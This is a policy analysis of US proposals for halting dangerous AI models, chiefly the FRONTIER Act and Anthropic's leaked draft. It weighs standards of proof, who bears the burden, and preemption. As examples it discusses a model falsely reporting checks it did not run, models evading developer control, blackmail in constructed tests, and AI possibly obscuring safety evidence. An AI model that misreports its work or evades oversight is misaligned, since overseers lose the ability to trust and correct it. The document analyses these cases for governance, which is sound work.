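Two proposals in Washington would write into law a power to stop a dangerous AI model, in place of improvised action like the halt of June 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the secretary of commerce order a halt and justify it afterward. A draft that Anthropic gave to congressional offices, which leaked in October, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before a halt. Neither proposal is law. After the June halt, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called federal legislation on such risks "an urgent necessity".

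### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the bill to a 269-page discussion draft that appeared seven weeks earlier. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Officials could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

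Section 8 lets the secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. Unlike the EU's power to withdraw models, it could therefore have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if that model was large enough.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect at once. It must describe the source of the risk, what the developer has to stop doing, and the conditions for lifting the order.

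The developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence supports the order". If the developer asks on March 11, the ruling is due by April 10 and the provisional order lapses on April 15, after 45 days. If it asks on March 2, the ruling is due by April 1 and the order lapses at most a week later.

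To continue the halt, the secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order requires a written finding of an imminent catastrophic risk, with the facts and reasons behind it. If the secretary has not ruled on the hearing by April 15, the provisional order lapses, and the secretary cannot impose another on the same use of the model unless the facts are materially different.

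A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. This is better than pesticide law, under which an emergency suspension can continue for years on the original evidence. But the bill does not require new tests or give the developer another hearing before a renewal, so the secretary could renew an order repeatedly by finding that nothing has changed.

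The developer can also apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The bill does not specify who bears the burden of proof on such an application. It would probably fall on the developer as the applicant, so a developer that did not request a hearing in time could have to prove that its model is safe enough.

The secretary can limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, or suspend a model only while certain safeguards are missing. For example, a hospital could keep using a model that is otherwise blocked, and investigators could run it in isolation. Such limits reduce the harm from a mistaken order, which justifies acting on weaker evidence. An order also covers modified versions of the model. It binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so it would not stop anyone else from running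 a downloaded copy.

### "Adequate evidence"

The bill uses the phrase "adequate evidence" once, in the sentence about the hearing, and does not define it. In federal procurement, the phrase means enough evidence to support a reasonable belief, and officials use that standard for temporary suspensions. A judge might well borrow that meaning, since a provisional order is also temporary, but could also decide that Congress meant something closer to a preponderance of the evidence.

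The choice would matter in a case like the Friday one. If the secretary thinks a model has a 40% chance of posing the kind of risk the bill describes, the order probably survives under the procurement meaning and fails under preponderance.

Two other passages help somewhat in interpreting "adequate evidence." Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support "a reasonable belief" that it happened. If "adequate evidence" has its procurement meaning, the secretary would need about as much confidence to halt a model as a developer needs to report an incident, though about a different claim. The drafters also could name a familiar standard when they wanted one, since they required anyone who sues a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

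A larger gap is that the FRONTIER Act sets no standard of proof for a final order. Procurement rules require stronger proof for debarment than for suspension. The Act only suggests that the secretary should be surer, by requiring a "finding" for a final order instead of a "preliminary determination". The default preponderance standard from *Steadman* probably does not apply, because it covers formal hearings. Congress normally signals those by calling for a decision "on the record", and this bill calls only for an "expedited hearing". A secretary could therefore turn a 45-day halt into a 90-day one on the same evidence and with the same confidence.

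The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks. The secretary can therefore avoid this requirement by not publishing any methods.

### What the secretary must find

An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or a user.

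The secretary therefore has to show a risk, but not that the harm will probably happen. Only the risk must be present or impending, whereas pesticide law requires serious harm to be substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could end. Read literally, the definition covers a model with a small chance of causing a disaster in three years, because the risk exists today. This would solve much of the problem with the word "imminent" in older emergency laws. A court might resist the literal reading, since it gives "imminent" almost no effect.

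Because the standard of proof is low and the claim to be proved is modest, the secretary could halt a model over a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose that "adequate evidence" means 40% confidence and that a 2% chance of catastrophe counts as material. The overall chance could then be as low as 0.8%, assuming the model is harmless if the suspicion is wrong. Under the cost formula, a halt at 0.8% makes sense if a missed catastrophe is at least 124 times as bad as a false halt. Most people would agree that an event that kills a million people is that much worse. But if the catastrophe would do $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is $8 million, which is less than the cost of switching off a widely used model.

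Section 8 does not require the secretary to consider those costs. Elsewhere, the bill's test for a developer's precautions is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the finding required for an emergency order covers only the risk. Since the secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, the secretary can still weigh the benefits. A judge might also find it arbitrary to ignore them.

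The payroll model would almost certainly stay on sale under this bill. A model that falsely reports having run a check arguably evades its user's control, but wrong salaries would not kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The pharmacy version is more dangerous, but it would probably stay on sale too, because the harm has to come from a single incident and thousands of separate dosing errors might not count as one.

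### Evasion and deception

Of the items on the list, evading control comes closest to misalignment, but evasion alone would not be enough. If a model copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing, the secretary would still have to explain how that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. The secretary would not have to prove that the model meant to escape, although a developer might argue that "evading" implies a purpose. That argument would have some force when a misconfigured test environment gave the model internet access, as happened in three of Anthropic's incidents.

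Developers must report several kinds of "critical safety incident", including loss of control of a model. As under California's SB 53, they must also report some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but not deception in tests designed to elicit it.

The definition of catastrophic risk has no such exception, so the secretary could rely on constructed tests when ordering a halt. The evidence could include the blackmail scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment*, despite the weaknesses described earlier. The secretary would depend on developers and evaluators to report such tests. Developers must publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, and large developers must also send the department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years,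 must also hire a licensed evaluator with access to their unredacted records. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that the duty to report could matter more than the standard of proof. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, so it would have had to report by about July 22, more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face. If the alert on June 27 had counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report by June 30, eleven days before the attack began. But the bill does not define loss of control, and the staff on call, who saw no need to stop the run, would probably have concluded that they had nothing to report.

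### Forty-five days without a judge

A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary issues a final one, except on certain constitutional grounds. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court may ever consider whether the evidence was adequate. The hearing offers limited protection, because the secretary who ordered the halt can also appoint the hearing officer and makes the decision.

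The secretary must send every order to four congressional committees within three days. The bill requires publication of final orders and renewals but not of provisional ones, so the public might not learn why a model had disappeared.

The exception for constitutional claims covers arguments that section 8, or the secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. As written, it does not cover a claim by a developer that accepts the law but says the secretary used it as punishment. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring such claims altogether. Still, the gap could matter in practice, because Anthropic won a case of roughly this kind against the Defense Department earlier in 2026.

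After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The developer then has the burden of persuasion. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who do so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill does protect developers by making Section 8 the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other order based on such a risk. Officials might try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as the risk that a model will reach a foreign intelligence service, which was part of the legal basis for the June letter to Anthropic.

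### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals that asked Congress to require independent testing of powerful models and to provide legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). The next month, Anthropic reportedly objected to one version of that authority, an ongoing injunction power for the Commerce Department. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that three senators had nearly agreed on a bill but put it on hold partly because of the company's objection.

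Politico published Anthropic's own draft on October 16. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page draft doesn't name the company, but a spokesperson confirmed that it was Anthropic's. The text was unfinished, with an empty section for findings and blanks for some penalties. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

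Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the conditions for blocking a model. The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. These conditions resemble the FRONTIER Act's, but a judge could narrow them considerably by reading "imminent" to mean that the harm is about to happen. A model that might evade its developer's controls next year would then not qualify.

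The procedure is very different. The Commerce Department must petition a single federal court in Washington, which can suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department must make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It must also consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

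Hashim quotes no standard of proof from the draft. If the text names none, the judge would probably apply the default in civil cases, a preponderance of the evidence. The department would then lose if the probability were 40%, whereas the secretary could probably win at that probability under the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, provisional order | FRONTIER Act, final order | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
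| Who orders the halt | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of commerce | Federal judge in Washington |
| Who must persuade | Secretary, if the developer requests a hearing | Not stated | Commerce Department |
| Standard of proof | Adequate evidence, undefined | Not stated | Preponderance, unless the text sets another |
| Proposition | Imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary view | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed catastrophe |
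| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable | 45 days at first |
| Review | Hearing within the department | Federal court, for arbitrariness | The judge decides from the start, without deference |

### Halt first or ask first?

The draft angered many people who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it requires the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving the model in use.

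That objection is partly right. A judge who reached this question would already have found an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and would be unlikely to forget it. But the judge would be weighing precise losses to the developer against an estimated danger, as in *Reserve Mining*, where the court gave extra weight to the costs it could predict. An instruction that mentions only the developer's losses could encourage the same bias.

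Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said "it should be guarded against abuse". He also accepted that the standard must not be so strict that officials could never use the power in a real emergency.

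The comparison is accurate about who decides, since workplace and chemical law also require the government to go to a judge. But it also supports the critics' fear, because the Environmental Protection Agency has rarely used its power to go to court over a chemical. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, adds that a judge can stop a dangerous workplace practice for a few days without first hearing the employer. He wants the same process, or a faster one, for AI models ("take it down first and we argue about it later") because some AI disasters could not be undone.

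The order of events matters more when the potential disaster is larger. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 2% chance each month of causing a catastrophe. Waiting two weeks for a judge then adds about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the damage would be $1 billion, the smallest amount either proposal covers, the expected cost of waiting is about $4 million, which is probably less than the cost of shutting down a popular model by mistake. If the damage would be $1 trillion, the expected cost is about $4 billion. Mowshowitz's position is therefore strong for the worst cases, while Cimino's is more reasonable near the bottom of the range.

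Cimino's worry about abuse is also reasonable. Anthropic had lost two models for 18 days in June because of a letter that contained no explanation, and under the FRONTIER Act a hostile secretary could impose a longer halt before any judge looked at the evidence. Mowshowitz shares the worry and suggests a formal power to halt that a developer could "quickly" challenge in court, but the FRONTIER Act does not provide for a quick challenge. Letting the Washington court review a provisional order within a week or so would address much of Cimino's concern without keeping a dangerous model running in the meantime.

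The critics' strongest argument is about evidence. According to Hashim, evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Mowshowitz notes that the department would still depend heavily on their findings, because it would probably have no other way to see inside the lab. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires evaluators to have a license and show that they are independent of the industry. The department could often meet even a preponderance standard with good evidence, but it might fail to meet a much lower one if it relied on a lenient audit.

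Hashim also argues that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. Cimino says it does not replace export controls or other national security powers. Both could be true if the ban, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, applies only to suspensions based on catastrophic risk. The two proposals would then limit other federal officials in much the same way and differ mainly in their effects on the states.

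### State laws

The federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" makes it unclear whether existing state duties would survive, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The June discussion draft instead proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

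None of those three state laws lets an official halt a model, so no power to do so would be lost if the bill overrode them. But the bill would prevent states from creating some such powers later, because it also forbids them to require approval before a release as a way of reducing catastrophic risk. It would not override laws that apply to everyone, such as California's unfair competition statute, so it would probably not block the suit that four nonprofit groups filed under that statute in San Francisco in November.

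Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. In the November suit, the groups ask a court for such a suspension. Anthropic is one of the defendants, but it last edited the draft in September, before the groups sued.

In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and that any preemption should be "surgical" (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Cimino conceded that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a lab is able to shut down its models.

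Preemption makes a badly chosen standard of proof harder to correct. If "adequate evidence" turned out to be too strict or too lenient, states could not try alternatives in the areas the federal law covers, and only Congress could change the phrase. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, argues that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve. The FRONTIER Act partly does this. It lets officials update the rules for evaluators and for developers' safety frameworks, but it does not expressly let them define the evidence needed for a halt.

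### After the leak

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on November 30 with five principles for AI legislation. A week later, he replied on X to a critic who doubted the company would support strong rules. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) that Amodei strongly disagreed and promised to back internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, and evaluators with access similar to an employee's. He also supported waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and rules that could delay or block a release when a model poses serious safety risks.

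Amodei admitted two mistakes about the draft: Anthropic should not have presented it as something that looked like a complete bill, and its preemption clause was too broad. Neither mistake concerns the burden of proof for a halt. But Amodei now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow in the areas it covers.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September 9. Anthropic's draft has no sponsor or bill number. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that AI legislation in Congress had largely stalled by the end of November. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass by early January, it expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats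 will then control both chambers and seem more willing to regulate AI, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

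## Who should bear the burden, and by what standard

When the new Congress meets in January, any bill on halting AI models will again have to specify who must prove what. The options are easiest to compare using a single case, such as the payroll model after the first batch of tests, when the false reports had raised the probability that it is dangerous from 5% to about 17%. For simplicity, we assume that the model is dangerous if and only if it is misaligned.

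### One file, five rules

| Rule | Payroll model at 17% | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Government proves misalignment by a preponderance | Stays on sale | More false reports, this time with a working tool |
| Government proves misalignment by clear and convincing evidence | Stays on sale | Those reports plus further evidence |
| Government shows a material risk by a preponderance | Comes off, if a 10% chance is material | Evidence that fewer than 2.7% of comparable models are dangerous |
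| Government shows adequate evidence for a short halt | Depends on whether the claim is misalignment or risk | A change in the claim |
| Developer shows reasonable assurance | Comes off | A clean rerun, or an independent check on every payment |

Suppose the evidence puts the probability that a model is misaligned at 17%. A government that had to prove misalignment would lose. Lowering the standard to the reasonable suspicion police need to stop someone would not help, because judges, on average, associate that standard with a probability of 42%. But if the government only had to prove that there is at least a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, it would win by a preponderance on the same evidence.

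A higher standard of proof for that claim might not help the developer either. Allowing for false reports, the chance that the model is dangerous is at least 10% if at least 2.7% of comparable models are dangerous. If the regulator is 80% sure that at least that many are, it wins even if it needs clear and convincing evidence. The outcome in this case therefore depends far more on which claim the regulator has to prove than on the standard of proof.

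The standard matters more as the evidence gets stronger. If the model files false reports again with a working tool, the probability that it is misaligned rises to about 65%. The government can then prove misalignment by a preponderance of the evidence, but not by clear and convincing evidence. The outcome also depends on what chance of misalignment counts as "material". The payroll model comes off the market if the threshold is 10% and stays on if it is 20%, so a legislature that lets officials set the threshold leaves most of the decision to them.

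Whether the evidence justifies a short halt depends on what it has to support. A 17% chance of misalignment hardly supports a reasonable belief that the model is misaligned, but it easily supports a reasonable belief that the model poses a material risk.

Suppose reasonable assurance means convincing the regulator that the chance of danger is below 3%. Since 5% of comparable models are dangerous, the developer would have failed this standard before anyone found a false report. A clean first batch of tests would have lowered the figure only to 3.4%, so the developer would have failed whatever those tests found. A clean rerun with a working tool would lower the figure to about 2%, so the developer has a strong reason to arrange one.

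### Putting the burden on developers

Supporters of this rule usually start with who holds the evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows the argument from Judge Christopher Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice. The court had declined to reopen New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests, and Weeramantry reasoned that the party threatening irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez adds that AI developers design the tests, interpret the results and shape what outsiders can examine, and that they have a large interest in keeping the model running.

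Developers have better access than regulators to evidence about their models. That is a very good reason to make them produce the evidence, but a weaker reason to make them persuade the regulator, because their advantage shrinks once they have handed over the model and the logs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects, a standard that neither AI developers nor drug companies could meet.

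Developers create the risk and profit from it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments decide how much risk to accept and that developers show they stay within that limit. This division makes sense, but, as the paper acknowledges, it depends on officials who can check the developers' claims.

The cost of testing also matters. The payroll developer could rerun 200 tasks with a working tool in an afternoon, while the regulator would first have to get access to the model. For the largest developers, even expensive tests cost little compared with training. A small company might not be able to afford them, which is why proposals for strict rules attract suspicion. When Dario Amodei called in June for a legal power to block dangerous deployments, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations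 that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. One answer is to cover only the largest companies, of which *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten in the United States.

However, the company selling a product may not hold the evidence. The payroll company, for example, might have built its software on another developer's model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial in which a customer, RobotCorp, tried to use Google DeepMind's safety case for one of its models. The case was that scheming by the model could not cause severe harm inside Google, so it did little for a company using the model elsewhere. According to the paper, there is no known safety case for a model being safe in any setting because it is aligned. A statute should therefore make the model's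 developer answer for the model's tendencies and the seller for the safeguards around it.

A developer with the burden of proof may also try to overwhelm the regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies use the volume and technical complexity of their information to gain control over regulatory decisions. Officials who have no time to read a 3,000-page file might accept it anyway. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) suggests some useful requirements: a structured argument, a list of remaining doubts, and an explanation of why each test result should hold in actual use.

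Anthropic anticipates in its safety policy that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and may by then be good at obscuring evidence. It therefore demands very high standards of evidence. As Perez points out, a high standard is a poor response to a system that can tamper with the evidence. Someone has to check the evidence with tools that the suspected model did not build.

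### Putting the burden on the government

The traditional argument for this rule is that people may do what the law does not forbid, and a government should have to explain why it wants to stop them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning those that older software does not pose. His firm invests in AI companies, but it is fair to ask what those risks are.

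A licensing rule might also conflict with the constitutional rights to free speech and due process. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a rule could be constitutional even if the First Amendment protects language models, because licensing procedures give developers enough legal safeguards. Whether they do depends entirely on the procedures, and the June halt of Anthropic's models had very few.

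The events of June are also the best evidence for worrying about political abuse. Days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Amodei had asked that any power to block models include "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

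Placing the burden of proof on the government does little to protect developers from a hostile official if the same official orders the halt and decides whether the evidence is good enough. Independent review protects developers better than a high standard of proof does, because a hostile official can usually claim to be 75% sure as easily as 50%.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes the case that halting deployment loses benefits. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, his article, reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of an earlier Mythos model. More than 80 security leaders called the June shutdown reckless because it took tools away from defenders. The think tank CEPA also concluded that the shutdown order ended up hurting defenders.

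Those losses were real, but probably smaller than the totals suggest if patching was the bottleneck, as Krikorian says. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs in open-source projects, and the projects had patched 97 of them, so 18 days without the model that finds the bugs may have done little to slow the fixes. Krikorian does not oppose all halts, but he wants a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks.

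Rivals abroad may not halt when American developers do. Krikorian points out that at about the time of the June order, two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, released strong models that anyone could download. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that any practical plan to slow AI needs a policy on China. Amodei's plan from September includes restrictions on China's access to chips and a deal that would require both countries to test models for alignment before release.

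This argument counts against some halts regardless of who bears the burden of proof, but it is much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. A criminal who loses access to Mythos can attack the same hospital with a rival model. But a model that would break into the hospital on its own stops being a threat when its developer switches it off. Customers who move to a Chinese model are then exposed to that model's tendencies, which may be better or worse.

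Little evidence exists on how often governments halt AI systems unnecessarily. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm from a public database, and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Because the database contains only harms, it can provide evidence of missed dangers but not of unnecessary halts.

### The evidence dilemma

The choice is hard because evidence about AI risks arrives slowly while the models improve quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

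Some researchers and politicians have called for "evidence-based AI policy". Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, think estimates of the probability of the most extreme risks are not even meaningful, because no past data exist to check them against.

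Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased because some harms are hard to measure and companies publish selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. A good record can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more evidence. They also criticize Bommasani's article for not listing the industry affiliations of five of its authors. The omission is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

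Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt these duties sooner, because they produce the missing evidence and cost little. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15 measures of this kind that they recommend, a government institute for testing AI.

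The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both accept that more demanding measures need better evidence. Permanently withdrawing the payroll model is far more demanding than making the developer rerun 200 tasks. A 45-day halt falls between the two, and is harder to justify if nobody uses the time to test.

### Why look?

If a bad test result can lead to a model being taken off the market, developers have a reason not to run the test. On the earlier assumptions, the first batch of tests would flag 115 of every 1,000 models, and most of those flagged would be safe. If each finding leads to a halt that costs the developer $20 million, running the test costs an average of $2.3 million on top of the price of the test itself. A developer that is confident in its model may well skip the test.

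Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns businesses about engineers who describe a possible design flaw in an email, because the email may turn up in a lawsuit. The warning has some basis. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about a car that caught fire after a rear-end collision, Ford's own crash tests helped the plaintiff win punitive damages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and conceal what investigators learn after an incident.

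People also avoid information for less calculated reasons. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which participants divided money with someone else and used uncertainty about the consequences as an excuse for selfish choices that still looked fair. These were individuals playing laboratory games, so the experiments are weak evidence of how a large company would behave.

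A law that punished companies for what they found would give them a reason to leave gaps in their monitoring, and those gaps are already large. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases. If misconduct appears in a single sample and the monitored samples are chosen at random, the monitors will miss it four times out of five. Nobody has shown that AI developers deliberately avoid looking, and Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face incident without being ordered to.

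### Making it pay to look

The most direct remedy is to require the tests, but this cannot make a developer test thoroughly. A rule to "test for honesty" would not have made the payroll developer test with a broken tool. Deadlines can also defeat a testing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes one proposed framework because developers could release a model if the government's evaluators did not finish in time. The rule for new chemicals is better because a company has to keep waiting if the agency is late.

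Outside evaluators can examine problems that developers would rather not look into. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Amodei's call for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", including tests for loss of control. Perez would give outside evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models, testing methods and safety cases, and to get an answer from the regulator when they object. The EU's panel of scientists has less power. It can warn that a model poses a risk, but only the Commission can force the developer to provide access.

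An evaluator that wants a developer to hire it again may be lenient. To address this, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that developers pay evaluators through a fund run by the regulator, and that no evaluator depend on one developer for more than a set share of its revenue. Eventually, the developer would choose one evaluator for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, the government would review both.

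Developers that disclose evidence of misalignment are easier to protect from fines than from a halt. ARI would never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find a problem through systematic audits, report it promptly and fix it, with exceptions for serious cases and bad faith. These protections don't cover a halt, which is not legally a punishment but costs the developer just as much as a fine. A regulator cannot promise to ignore a dangerous model just because the developer was honest about it, but it could promise a milder first step, such as restrictions instead of a halt while the developer reruns the test.

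A Connecticut pilot program illustrates the risk of too much protection. Under the program, which begins in 2027, the state may approve up to five organizations to check AI models. Their findings can help decide some private injury suits, but the law generally bars the state from using them in its own enforcement. Developers can therefore be candid, but a regulator could not use the findings to justify a halt.

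Employees can reveal evidence that their company does not disclose. According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who knew only about the false payroll reports would probably not be protected. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) also recommends rewarding whistleblowers, but warns that companies might use a very generous program as an excuse to resist audits.

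The regulator could also draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have had it. Refusing the test in the example would then lead to the same $20 million halt as failing it, so the developer would be better off running the test. American judges use this power cautiously. In federal civil cases, they may presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from its opponent.

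A missing test result is evidence of danger only if developers with dangerous models are more likely to skip the test than developers with safe ones. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second skip it, a missing result raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 14%. If everyone skips it, a missing result leaves the probability unchanged. An adverse inference therefore works best when testing is required, because missing results are then unusual. The inference should not apply when a developer has a good reason for the missing result, as when OpenAI cut off access to its main model after the Hugging Face incident.

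### A burden that shifts

Under this design, the government has to prove only that a defined trigger has occurred. The developer must then show that the model is safe enough. Drug law already works roughly this way after approval. A trigger for AI might be a model making false statements about its own work that someone outside the company can reproduce.

The 14 false reports would meet this trigger if the regulator could reproduce them. But the statute must also change what the developer has to prove. If the developer only has to show that the model is probably not dangerous, it wins immediately, because the model has an 83% chance of being safe. If the developer must show that the chance of danger is below 3%, it needs a clean rerun.

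This design leaves most safe models alone. On the earlier assumptions, the trigger would flag 20 of the 50 dangerous models in every 1,000, along with 95 safe ones. A rerun with a working tool would then fail 18 of those dangerous models and about ten of the safe ones. But the other 30 dangerous models would never set off the trigger. Making every developer run the better test would catch 45 of the 50, but would also flag 95 safe models. The trigger is therefore preferable unless missing a dangerous model would be much worse than halting a safe one.

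A developer can try to stay just outside the definition of what it must report. *Deviant Machines* concludes that nearly every incident it examines seems to fall outside California's narrow definition of reportable deception. Perez describes a related problem, the "self-judging trigger", where the company decides whether it has met the threshold. For Europe, Perez proposes that credible evidence from the companies using a system should oblige the authorities to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

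A good definition is also hard to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in July 2025 that the dangerous properties of models were too murky and contested to use as legal triggers, though they allowed that a robust tendency toward harmful deception might eventually qualify. The incidents of summer 2026 make the definition easier to write, because breaking into another company's systems is a much clearer trigger than "scheming".

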